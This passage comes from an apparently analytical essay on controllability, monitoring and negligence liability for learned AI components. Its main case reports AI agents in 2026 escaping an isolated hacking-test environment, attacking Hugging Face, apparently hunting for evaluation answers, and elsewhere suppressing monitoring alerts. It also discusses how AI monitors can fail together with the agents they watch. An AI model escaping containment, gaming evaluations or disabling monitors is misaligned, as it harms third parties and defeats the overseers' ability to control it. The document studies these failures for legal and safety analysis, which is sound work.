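Here *AB* is also (1, 0), so the two columns are identical and the rank is 1 instead of 2. Neither *u* nor *x*₁ appears in the second equation, so the operator cannot influence *x*₂. If *x*₂ starts at 0.01, it will reach about 220 after five units of time whatever the operator does. Lewis (2001) points out in *Reachability and Observability* that an engineer can repair such a system by adding inputs. Changing the existing input can also work. With *B* = (1, 1), *AB* is (1, 2), the rank is 2, and one input can steer both numbers because they respond at different rates.

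Observability, the counterpart of controllability, is whether the state can be worked out from records of the inputs and outputs. The output is *y* = *Cx*, and the system is observable if the rows *C*, *CA*, …, *CA*ⁿ⁻¹ have rank *n*. With *C* = (1, 1), a sensor measures only the sum of *x*₁ and *x*₂, but *CA* is (1, 2), so the rate at which the output changes supplies the information needed to separate them. If there is no input and the output is 5 and rising at a rate of 7, then *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 5 and *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ = 7, so *x*₁ is 3 and *x*₂ is 2. With *C* = (1, 0), the sensor measures only *x*₁. *CA* is also (1, 0), so no record of the sensor's readings, however long, will reveal *x*₂.

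Now suppose that *B* and *C* are both (1, 0) and the operator sets *u* = −2*x*₁. The sensor shows *x*₁ falling smoothly to zero, so the system appears to be under perfect control while *x*₂ grows without limit. Gilbert calls such cases "hidden instabilities" and warns that they can physically damage a system. A good record of outputs is therefore weak evidence of safety if the outputs omit the states that can cause harm.

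Passing the rank test does not make a system safe either, because the test does not account for how strong the input can be. If *u* must stay between −1 and 1, an *x*₁ that starts at 2 will keep growing even if the operator applies the strongest opposing input. Failing the test may also be harmless. If the 2 in *A* were −2, the operator still could not influence *x*₂, but *x*₂ would shrink toward zero on its own.

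### Whether people can avert the harm

Carmakers use "controllability" in a different sense, to mean how easily the driver, passengers or others nearby could avoid harm after something has gone wrong. Engineers estimate this under ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), prepared for the US road safety regulator, applies the standard to systems that keep a car in the middle of its lane.

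The classes run from C0, "controllable in general", to C3, "difficult to control or uncontrollable", so a higher number means less control. Engineers combine this class with one for the severity of the possible injuries (S0 to S3) and one for how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous (E0 to E4). The combination determines how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the system, from level A to level D, the strictest. "QM" means that ordinary quality management is enough. For the most severe injuries, S3, the levels are:

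| Exposure | C1: simply controllable | C2: normally controllable | C3: difficult to control or uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **E1: very low** | QM | QM | A |
| **E2: low** | QM | A | B |
| **E3: medium** | A | B | C |
| **E4: high** | B | C | D |

(If no class is zero, one can get the level by adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.)

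An engineer might rate a fault that jerks the steering wheel at motorway speed as S3 and E4. If drivers normally have their hands on the wheel and can correct the car, the controllability rating might be C2, which makes the level C. If drivers have stopped paying attention, the rating becomes C3 and the level D, even though the electronics are the same. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* stresses that controllability means control by the driver, not by the vehicle's electronics. Brewer and colleagues gave the worst controllability rating to every vehicle at automation Levels 4 and 5, because some designs have no steering wheel or pedals. Even a car that steers itself superbly can therefore count as uncontrollable. This is sensible, because software needs stricter development when nobody can step in if it fails.

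Brewer and colleagues also considered how drivers behave when making their ratings. In simulator studies, drivers who had spent less than an hour in an automated car took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake than when driving manually. Other studies suggested that a driver might need about ten seconds to refocus on the road, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 300 metres. Brewer and colleagues therefore assessed Level 2 cars, whose drivers are supposed to supervise constantly, once with an attentive driver and once with an inattentive one, and described inattention as foreseeable misuse.

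The choice between C2 and C3 is still a matter of judgement. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), a critique of the rating method, identifies controllability as the critical factor but finds it unclear what evidence should support a rating. A manufacturer that wants to save money has a reason to assume that the driver will be alert. But its engineers have to record that assumption, and a court that doesn't understand the software can still ask whether the assumption was reasonable.

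Learned components fit awkwardly into the standard for another reason. The standard covers functional safety, which concerns hazards that arise when electronics malfunction. A learned component that mistakes a crack in the road for a lane marking may be working as training left it, with no hardware fault or departure from the design. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the standard uses "controller" for almost any embedded software that turns inputs and objectives into commands, so a learned component can still count as one.

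### Whether someone can intervene

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, offers guidance to organisations in any industry. It defines controllability as a controller's ability to intervene in the system's functioning. The controller may be an authorised person or another external agent, such as a second program. The system must let the controller see its state and must carry out instructions that change that state.

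These conditions are observability and controllability, stated without equations. An opaque component can be observable, because its visible state may consist of outward characteristics instead of internal numbers. ISO/IEC recommend controllability for systems that are not fully explainable or verifiable, and call it a technical prerequisite for human oversight.

They define a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, including any whose safety is uncertain, so an operator who cannot tell what a system is doing must treat it as unsafe. A system is out of control if it is in an unsafe state and cannot receive or execute feasible instructions, perhaps because a communication link has failed.

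The trading firm in the wheat case could formally satisfy both conditions with a screen that shows how many orders the component has cancelled and a button that disconnects it. But the component placed and cancelled the fake orders within a second, so the price would have fallen before anyone reached the button. ISO/IEC recommend designing each state to last long enough for someone to test it and act on it. At this speed, only another program could do so. Even a fast disconnection might not be safe, since the firm could be left holding contracts that it can't sell. The specification therefore also covers the time, resources and side effects involved in taking control, but it doesn't specify who should be in charge.

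### A simple monitor around an untrusted component

When a person would be too slow to intervene, engineers can surround an untrusted component with simpler software that they trust. A monitor checks each proposed action, and a fallback program takes over if the action would take the system outside agreed limits. The Simplex architecture is a well-known version of this design. Brewer and colleagues' list of safety strategies for cars includes similar elements, such as detecting faults, moving to a safe state, and choosing between conflicting commands.

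Suppose a learned component sets the speed of a robot cart in a warehouse. The distance that the cart needs to stop is at most

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*),

where *t* is the longest time before the monitor checks again and the brakes respond, *v* is the highest speed that the cart could reach in that time, and *a* is how quickly the brakes slow it. At 4 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 2 metres per second squared, *d* is 2 + 4 = 6 metres. The monitor lets the component choose the speed only while more than *d* metres are clear ahead, and otherwise it brakes.

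As long as obstacles stand still, the cart will not hit one, even if the component is broken or somebody has tampered with it. The proof uses only the physics of the cart, so nobody needs to know why the component chose a speed. However, the monitor must act early enough, because starting to brake with 5 metres left would be too late. In general, the monitor must allow the system to enter only states from which the fallback can keep it safe.

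This guarantee depends on its assumptions. On an oily floor, where the cart can slow at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop and the proof no longer holds. The monitor also needs a measurement of how far ahead the floor is clear. A laser can provide this directly, but if the monitor relies on a camera and a second learned component to recognise obstacles, the part the engineers meant to trust depends on an untrusted component.

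A monitor is also only as good as the limit it enforces. The wheat firm could probably have saved the cooperative by blocking large orders, or by making the component leave every order open for at least a minute. But a strict limit would block some legitimate trades, since honest traders also cancel orders when prices change. A slower scheme might also stay within the limit.

In *All Agents Created Equal?*, Lerch discusses a German rule under which an autonomous vehicle must fall back to a "risk-minimal" state, such as stopping in a safe place, if it could continue only by breaking traffic rules. He asks whether a manufacturer may train the vehicle to do this or must write it as an explicit rule. No manufacturer can promise that any mechanism will always work, since ordinary brakes fail too. But Lerch thinks people can expect a correctly written safeguard where one is feasible at a proportionate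 cost.

### What engineers do without a state equation

The rank tests do not carry over to most learned components. The weights define exactly how the wheat component turns inputs into outputs, but what happens next depends on other traders, whose behaviour nobody has equations for. Nobody could say which internal numbers correspond to honest trading, either. The controllability classes for vehicles carry over in part, because they concern what people can do after a failure, but somebody has to anticipate the failure first. Intervention and monitoring carry over best because they work from outside the component.

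The cart shows that control theory is still useful for the system the component steers. When engineers have no equation for that system either, they rely on requirements, operating limits, test evidence and safety cases.

In safety-critical fields such as aviation, engineers begin with invariants, which are properties that must always hold. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, gives the example that moving a cockpit control should always move the corresponding surface of the aircraft. Engineers might therefore require several actuators, so that the others still work if one fails. Operating limits confine a system to conditions for which there is evidence. A hospital might use an X-ray reader only on adults, for instance, and only with the types of scanner on which the developer tested it. Testing then shows how often the component fails under those conditions, though it cannot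 prove that it will never fail.

A safety case, which Kroll calls an assurance case, is a document that brings this material together to convince a sceptical expert. It states a claim about the system, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. The wheat firm might claim that its component cannot move the price by more than 0.1 percent in a minute. The firm would argue that only large orders can move the price that far, and that a separate program rejects any order that would take the component's total above twenty contracts. The evidence would be tests of that program and market records showing how little twenty contracts affect the price. The firm would also have to state its assumptions, such as that the market is as busy as it was when the records were collected.

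If the price later fell by 2 percent, an investigator could check which of these statements was false. That is easier than finding out what a million weights were doing. But the firm writes its own safety case and chooses which claim it makes. A case about the size of price movements would not show whether the component misled other traders.

### Kroll's argument against inscrutability

Kroll argues that calling a computer system inscrutable is a category error, because the important questions concern the people who built it and put it to use. Somebody chose the system for a purpose and decided it was good enough, and that person must have had reasons that others can examine. He attributes opacity to the unequal power between those who run systems and those affected by them. He even says that no system is wholly inscrutable.

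Kroll describes two ways to understand a system. Intensional understanding comes from its goals, requirements and design. An investigator would ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered and rejected, and why, and how they know the finished system meets the requirements. Responsible organisations keep records that answer these questions. Extensional understanding comes from measuring inputs, outputs and results in the world, which outsiders can sometimes do without seeing the design.

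Kroll's example of an outside audit is a study by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, the risk-scoring program from the *Loomis* case. ProPublica found that, among people who were not rearrested, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have received a high-risk score. Kroll notes that this disparity follows mathematically if arrest rates differ between the groups and a score has to mean the same for everyone.

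Invented figures show how this happens. Suppose a tool labels 500 of 1,000 people in one group as high-risk, and 200 of 1,000 in another. In both groups, the police later rearrest 70 percent of the people with that label and 20 percent of the rest, so the label means the same in each. But among people whom the police never rearrest, the tool wrongly labelled 150 of 550 (27 percent) in the first group and 60 of 700 (9 percent) in the second. Someone has to decide whether the label meaning the same in both groups matters more than equal error rates, and a court can examine that decision even if the tool is a strong black box.

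Kroll is also sceptical of explanations for individual outputs, which can be "just-so" stories that make a mistaken model more convincing. A system can produce an explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, and people tend to trust machine output. He imagines a lender whose model learns that well-dressed borrowers repay their loans. An accurate explanation of a rejection would be that the applicant's clothes were shabby. But nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and borrowers could easily exploit the rule, so the lender should have rejected the model during validation.

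Kroll calls it "malpractice" for a company to apply machine learning to data without considering what the results should represent, or to fail to make a system's results reproducible when they should be. He also rejects the comparison that Balkin and other scholars have drawn between a system's effects and pollution or nuisance. In his view, calling the effects unforeseeable excuses the failure in advance. Doctors cannot foresee every outcome either, and the law still holds them to a standard of care.

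This is a good answer to a company that says it cannot be judged because nobody understands its software. If the wheat firm has no record of why it thought the component was fit to trade unsupervised, the missing record is itself evidence of carelessness. But Kroll asks why somebody thought the component was good enough to use, not why it produced a particular output, which was Bathaee's question. The records may settle a negligence claim, but they won't show whether a dominant company's software removed a feature to exclude a rival, and they may not show that better testing would have prevented the cooperative's loss.

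Another important limit of the comparison with medicine is that software has less developed professional standards. Medicine's standards let a court compare a surgeon with other competent surgeons. Kroll says that a mistake is malpractice only if more responsible behaviour could have avoided the bad outcome. In 2018 he thought that what counted as sufficiently responsible behaviour in software was "almost entirely unexplored". Documents such as the ISO/IEC specification now fill part of this gap, but a company can follow guidance on intervention and still choose the wrong objective.

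### When nobody can write the specification

Engineers verify a system by comparing it with a specification, a description of what it should do. The most serious objection to Kroll is that people often use machine learning because they cannot write a specification. Nobody can define a tumour as a pattern of pixels. If someone could, a programmer might write the definition as a rule instead of training a model. The developer can supply thousands of labelled images as examples, but these do not specify what the component should do with a new image.

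Programmers can sometimes prove that a conventional program gives the right output for every permitted input. Lerch says nobody can yet do this for machine learning, because it would require understanding what happens inside the model. People can only test the model, and for something like driving they cannot test every possible situation.

This is too broad, because some proofs about a network require no such understanding. Take a tiny one that calculates

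output = 3 × max(0, *p*) − 2 × max(0, *q*),

where *p* and *q* lie between 0 and 1. The output must lie between −2 and 3, whatever *p* and *q* represent. Analysts can work out limits for larger networks layer by layer in the same way, though the limits they obtain may become too loose to be useful. It is possible to prove that a component will never request more than a certain dose or speed, because that requirement is easy to write down. It is not possible to prove that a component recognises every tumour, because no formula says what a tumour looks like. The missing specification is the obstacle there, and would remain even if the network were easy to read.

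Kroll partly answers this objection. He accepts that matching a specification shows fitness for purpose only if the specification reflects the right goals, and he also wants developers to test systems in the real world. A hospital can require a tumour detector to find at least 95 percent of the cancers that a panel of specialists finds, without defining a tumour. It can also require a doctor to review every scan that the component marks as uncertain. The hospital can check both requirements. But a detector can meet the first and still miss one in twenty of those cancers, so compliance is weak evidence of whether a particular patient was wronged.

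### Correct software and defective products

Even a complete specification would not settle liability. Software is technically correct if it does what its specification requires, but it is legally defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Lerch explains why software can meet one standard without meeting the other, and a robot lawnmower illustrates the possibilities.

| | The mower is safe enough | The mower is defective |
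|---|---|---|
| **The software meets its specification** | The blades stop half a second after someone lifts the mower, as the specification requires, and people could not reasonably expect more. | The specification allows five seconds. The blades take five seconds and injure a child. |
| **The software departs from its specification** | The mower plays the wrong tune when it finishes. | The specification allows half a second, but a coding error makes it five. |

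In the top right-hand corner, the fault lies in the specification, and the manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that its engineers followed it. The same problem would arise if the wheat developer's specification said only that the component must maximise profit and obey the exchange's limit on order size, because the component met those requirements in full.

Courts often decide whether a design is defective by comparing the risk with the cost of avoiding it. Lerch argues that this test may be stricter for hand-written rules than for learned components. An error in a written rule is usually cheap to fix once found, so a dangerous one will nearly always count as a defect. A learned component can only approximate the right behaviour, and its manufacturer may meet the standard by showing that it tested the component enough. Lerch worries that manufacturers will therefore choose machine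 learning to escape the stricter standard.

Manufacturers would have less to gain if courts treated the choice of machine learning as a design decision in its own right. Lerch would accept an approximate method only where a correct one is too expensive or would take too long to compute. A manufacturer that trained a network to detect when someone lifted the mower, when a cheap tilt switch would have worked, could not defend itself merely by showing how often it had tested the network.

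No switch can recognise a child's hand in long grass, so in that case the court would have to decide how much testing was enough. Lerch considers two ways of treating the cost of that testing. If it counts as a cost of making the product safe, the manufacturer can argue that further tests would have cost more than they were worth. If it counts as a cost of discovering a defect, the manufacturer has a defence only if the state of science and technology made the defect undiscoverable at any expense. Lerch prefers the first treatment, which is more lenient to the manufacturer, because testing can never be complete.

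## Does unpredictable output make a harm unforeseeable?

Testing can never be complete, so after an accident a developer can often truthfully say that nobody predicted what its component would do. Bathaee concludes that the harm was therefore also unforeseeable, and that proximate cause can't be established unless courts adopt a looser test, such as his test of conceivable harm.

Writers who hold the other views give less weight to prediction. Negligence law partly supports them, because only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, but someone still has to decide what counts as a kind of harm.

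Bathaee's inference also conflates predicting a system's individual outputs with predicting their overall results. AlphaGo's programmers could not predict its moves, but they could predict that it would usually win and that the worst it could do was lose a game of Go.

### Single outputs and rates

Suppose that a learned component suggests drug doses, that one suggestion in every 100,000 is dangerously wrong, and that doctors use it 10 million times a year. The expected number of dangerous suggestions is

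10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100.

Nobody can predict which patients will receive the faulty outputs, but anyone who knows the rate can predict that there will be about 100 in a year and that a year with none is practically impossible.

A failure can also look more likely to one party than to another. A clinic that uses the component 1,000 times a year has only about a 1 percent chance of seeing a dangerous suggestion, so its doctors might reasonably regard the danger as remote. The developer, which serves every clinic, can be almost sure that a dangerous suggestion will occur at one of them. American tort law tends not to treat such statistical knowledge as intent, but knowing the failure rate is more than enough to make the harm foreseeable in negligence.

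A known rate also helps a court decide whether the developer was careful. American juries consider how likely an injury was, how severe it might be and what precautions were available, as the legal researcher Cecil Abungu explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026). In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge, a federal appeals court put this as a comparison. A defendant is careless if

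*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* is the size of the loss. If each dangerous dose does $200,000 of harm, the component does $20 million of harm a year. A second check that catches half the errors would prevent $10 million of it, so a developer that refused to spend $3 million on the check would be careless. It would not need to spend $15 million. Neither conclusion requires anyone to predict a single output. (The patients harmed by the other 50 errors may get nothing, since the developer that paid for the check took reasonable care.)

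Unpredictable outputs are a poor excuse for a developer that knows how often its component fails. Bathaee's argument is stronger when nobody knows the failure rate, as with a new component.

### What clean tests can prove

Developers usually estimate a failure rate by testing. Suppose that a component passes *n* tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when

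*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

At a higher rate, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty. Statisticians therefore say that *n* clean tests support, at 95 percent confidence, only the claim that the rate is below about 3/*n*. (For the fifty trials in which Gervais and Nay's agent never changed its goal, this gives the figure of 6 percent.)

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate they leave open | Failures at that rate in 10 million uses |
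|---|---|---|
| **1,000** | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| **30,000** | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| **300,000** | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| **3,000,000** | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

These are upper limits. A component that passes 1,000 tests may never fail, but the tests do not let its developer rule out 30,000 failures. That much testing may be enough if a failure would only misspell a name. For a component that handles drug doses, a careful developer would run more tests or first release it to a few supervised clinics.

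The arithmetic also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose that the developer tested the component only on adults, that one patient in a hundred is a child, and that the component gets one child's dose in a hundred dangerously wrong. Dangerous errors in children's doses would then occur in 1 in 10,000 uses, or 1,000 times in 10 million uses. Even 300,000 clean tests on adults would not reveal them. But it would be hard to call the harm unforeseeable, because any doctor could have told the developer that children need different doses. A gap in the tests does not by itself show that nobody could have known about a danger.

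A single failed test proves that a component can fail in a particular way, which passing tests can never rule out. After that, the developer can hardly call another failure of the same sort unforeseeable, so a developer might prefer not to test. Negligence law partly removes this incentive because liability depends on what the developer should have known as well as what it knew.

### How broadly to describe the risk

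Anyone who counts failures must first decide what counts as a failure, and courts make a similar choice when they describe a risk. Two British decisions from the 1960s, one Scottish and one English, show how much can depend on that choice.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, the paraffin vapour exploded, and he was badly burned. The House of Lords held that burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though nobody would have expected an explosion, and the boy won. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, a factory worker let an asbestos-cement cover slip into a vat of molten liquid. Nobody then knew that the heat would break down the cover chemically. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal accepted that injury from a splash was foreseeable,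 but it treated an eruption as a different kind of accident, and the man lost.

The boy would probably have lost and the man won if the courts had asked different questions, about explosions in the boy's case and burns from hot liquid in the man's. *Doughty* also shows that a harm can be unforeseeable even when the process that causes it is predictable. The chemistry would have worked the same way every time, but nobody knew about it yet.

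The wheat case leaves room for the same argument:

| How a lawyer might describe the risk | Could the firm have anticipated it? |
|---|---|
| Thousands of sell orders, nearly all cancelled within a second, push down the price of wheat. | Probably not, unless somebody had seen the component do it. |
| An unsupervised trading program distorts a price and costs other traders money. | Yes. |
| A computer program causes somebody a loss. | Yes, and so could every firm that has ever used one. |

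The firm's lawyer would choose the first description, and the cooperative's lawyer would choose the second. The third would help any claimant against any defendant, so it cannot be right.

American courts make this choice at three stages of a negligence case. A judge first decides whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care. If so, a jury usually decides whether the defendant breached the duty and whether the breach was a proximate cause of the injury. At the breach stage, juries take a fairly broad view. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi about two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because each exposed others to the same range of dangers.

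For proximate cause, the jury looks more closely at the particular accident. The injury must be of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk, and Abungu writes that a claim can fail if the harm came through an unexpected chain of events. One case he cites, *Bunting v. Hogsett*, suggests that courts can be generous about this. A collision sent a railway engine around a circular track until it crashed again and injured a passenger, and the court still found the injury foreseeable.

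### The defence that the causal pathway was novel

Abungu expects developers to describe a failure as narrowly as possible. He imagines a hospital where an AI agent schedules operations and assigns operating rooms. The agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer would say that the error came from an unexpected interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and that no reasonable developer could have anticipated that precise failure. This may well be true, and a similar claim will be true of most accidents with learned components.

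In some states, the argument could end the case before a jury hears it. Abungu cites New York, where judges look closely at the particular facts when deciding whether there was a duty. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty stage and leave it for the jury to consider later. Abungu proposes that courts that still examine particular facts recognise a broad category of foreseeable harm, covering any personal injury that results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent. (A misaligned system behaves in ways that conflict with what people intended.) The patient's family would then get past the duty stage without showing that anyone could have predicted the scheduling error.

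He justifies this by arguing that developers choose opacity. Drawing on Selbst and colleagues' account of abstraction, he says that developers could use simpler models that people can read, such as short decision trees, but prefer complex ones because they perform better. He considers it unfair to let developers benefit from unpredictability they engineered.

This argument is persuasive where a simple model could have performed the task. For many tasks no such model exists, so the developer could only choose whether to build the agent at all, and building it is usually profitable. But basing liability on that choice makes every developer of a complex agent responsible for its unpredictability, however careful the developer was. That is closer to an argument for strict liability than for a change to negligence. Abungu acknowledges that many of the usual arguments for strict liability would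 also support his proposal.

A developer could reply that a broad enough category makes any harm foreseeable. Misuse, misalignment and malfunction cover almost every way an agent could hurt someone, so calling such injuries foreseeable means little more than that agents can hurt people. Foreseeability would then no longer separate the accidents a developer should have prevented from those it could not have prevented.

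Abungu answers that his category covers only personal injury and applies only at the duty stage. The developer could still show the jury that it took reasonable care and that the particular harm was not foreseeable. These limits meet much of the objection, since a developer can owe a duty of care without having been careless. But the developer can make the same argument about a novel pathway when the jury considers proximate cause, and Abungu would leave the law at that stage as it is. His proposal would get more families in front of a jury, but it would not settle how broadly the jury should describe the risk.

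The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. Someone who hands a loaded gun to a child is careless because the child might shoot somebody. If the child drops the gun and breaks a toe, the injury falls outside that risk, even though anyone could foresee that a child might drop something heavy. Under this approach, the jury would identify the precaution that the defendant failed to take and ask what it was supposed to prevent. A careful firm tests a trading program partly to find out whether it distorts prices, so the cooperative's loss falls within the risk even though nobody imagined one-second orders.

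This method describes the harm more broadly than the defendant would like, but more narrowly than "a computer program causes somebody a loss". It works less well when the claimant argues that the developer should not have released the component at all. The precaution would then be to keep the component off the market, which would have prevented every harm it could do, so the category of harm becomes almost unlimited again. The court in *Walters* declined to treat the release of an error-prone chatbot as negligent in itself.

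### The attack on Hugging Face

A case now before the Californian courts depends largely on what a developer should have expected. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models, running them as agents in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California says the attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said that the intruders accessed five customer datasets and seemed to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The evaluation group METR, which investigated the agents' motives, thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation calculated their scores. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models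 had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, so the two sides agree on the main event, but they disagree about fault.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. The state wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. It has not sued for negligence, so the court may never have to decide what a reasonable developer would have foreseen. But the state's argument that OpenAI was at fault depends heavily on foreseeability.

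The California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and makes several allegations in support:

- OpenAI knew that its models "do not behave predictably" and often take destructive or deceptive steps to complete a task.
- It left out or removed safeguards that it builds into the models it releases to the public.
- It tested the models in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight.
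- In the weeks before the attack, it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

The first allegation reverses Bathaee's argument, because California treats OpenAI's awareness of the unpredictability as a reason to expect harm. California's argument is stronger, though unpredictability alone would not make harm foreseeable, since nearly every large learned component is somewhat unpredictable. But OpenAI was also testing models that were good at hacking, with safeguards missing, on tasks that rewarded hacking. Someone who knew all that could foresee that unexpected behavior might take the form of a break-in.

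The isolated environment is also evidence that OpenAI expected something of the kind, because there would have been little reason to cut the agents off from the internet if nobody thought they might misuse it. OpenAI could respond that it saw the danger and took a sensible precaution, which failed. That would be a respectable defence against a charge of carelessness, but it would concede that the danger was foreseeable.

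The last allegation matters most. If agents had already escaped and used other people's computers, OpenAI only had to notice this rather than predict anything. The phrase "ignored or missed" covers two states of mind that the law treats very differently. Staff who saw the signs and carried on may have been reckless, while staff who overlooked signs that a careful company would have caught were negligent. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. That makes it less likely that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening, but it also suggests that the monitoring was poor.

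California also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports the state's allegation that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The total includes the attack on Hugging Face itself, which Bonta called "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement reported in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The complaint's introduction gives no dates for the rest, and only incidents before the July attack could have warned OpenAI about it.

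The number also doesn't give a failure rate, which depends on how many tests OpenAI ran. Eighty failures would be 8 percent of 1,000 tests but 0.008 percent of a million. The incidents may also have differed greatly in seriousness. Even so, a single earlier case in which an agent reached an outside computer would be strong evidence that this kind of harm was foreseeable. If OpenAI found such a case only by searching its records after July, a court deciding a negligence claim could still ask whether a careful company would have searched them sooner.

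OpenAI's public response hardly touches on foreseeability. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that since the attack the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The spokesperson also complained that California seemed to be targeting OpenAI alone for a problem that all the leading AI laboratories had found.

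The steps OpenAI took after July bear on whether it needs a court order now, but they do not show that it was careful beforehand. The remark about other laboratories could help or hurt OpenAI. If its precautions were as good as everyone else's, that is some evidence that they were reasonable, though Abungu notes that American courts can find a whole industry's custom inadequate. If every major laboratory knew about the problem before July, the harm was plainly foreseeable, but if they learned of it only afterwards, the remark does not show what OpenAI should have expected.

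Hindsight can mislead in the state's favour too. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosure is a good reason to worry about future tests, but it is evidence of what anyone should have known in July only if OpenAI had the same information then.

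A defence lawyer in a negligence case could still argue that the pathway to harm was novel, but the argument would probably fail under the *Restatement*'s approach. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI imagined that hundreds of agents would work together for more than two days to attack that particular company. Ordinary testing might not have revealed this possibility either, because the 3/*n* rule assumes independent tests, and thousands of clean runs with one agent at a time are weak evidence of how hundreds behave together. But isolation is meant to keep agents away from other people's computers, and these agents reached them, so the number of agents and the way they cooperated are details of the mechanism.

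Abungu's broader category would not help Hugging Face, since nobody suffered a personal injury. It also would not be much needed in the next case of this kind. The first company to have an unusual accident has the best claim that it was unforeseeable, but after July 2026 no developer can make that claim about an agent that breaks out of a hacking test.

### What a developer can know in advance

Abungu attributes a more careful version of Bathaee's argument to Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland. If nobody can forecast every way a component might cause harm, nobody can know which precautions or tests would be enough. Unpredictability would then make it hard to prove a breach of duty as well as proximate cause.

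Some precautions work even when nobody can predict what a component will do. A limit on the size of orders restrains a trading component whatever tactic it has learned, and a properly isolated computer contains a hacking agent whatever it does. These precautions do little against harms caused by the kind of output a component is meant to produce. A chatbot has to be able to write about people, for example, and no limit on its connections to other systems will stop it from writing something false about them.

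It may also be hard to predict how well precautions will work. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) mentions testimony to Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If one learned component supervises another, the developer has to estimate two failure rates, and the components may fail on the same occasions. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one test in 1,000 and its monitor misses one incident in 100. If the failures were independent, misbehaviour would go unnoticed in one test in 100,000. If the agent misbehaves mostly in situations where the monitor also tends to fail, the figure could be close to one in 1,000.

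Developers cannot estimate the rate of the worst harms by counting failures, because they cannot run repeated trials of a catastrophe. They must rely on indirect evidence, such as a model's capabilities and its behavior in smaller tests. Anthropic used such evidence to argue that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR examined the argument in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026).

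METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

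Suppose one of these models later caused a serious accident. Anthropic could point out that it had assessed the risk and that an independent reviewer had agreed with its conclusion, which would be evidence of care. But Anthropic could not easily argue that its assessment had made the accident unforeseeable, because a method that might miss a higher risk gives only weak grounds for believing that the risk is low. A reasonable developer that knew its method had this limitation would allow for it, for example by keeping a model away from settings where an undetected fault could do great damage.

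METR's reason for agreeing also holds only while models have limited capabilities. If a model is safe mainly because it cannot do much harm, its assessment is weak evidence about the safety of a more capable successor, even one trained in exactly the same way. A developer that relied on last year's assessment for this year's model would make the same mistake as a drug developer that tested doses only on adults for a drug also meant for children.

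None of this would be enough for a criminal charge that requires awareness of a substantial risk, as recklessness does. Someone who reads that the evidence for safety is weak learns that the risk could be higher than the company thinks, not that it is high. A negligence claimant would need to show only that a careful company would have done more after reading the same review.

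## What can be learned by changing the inputs?

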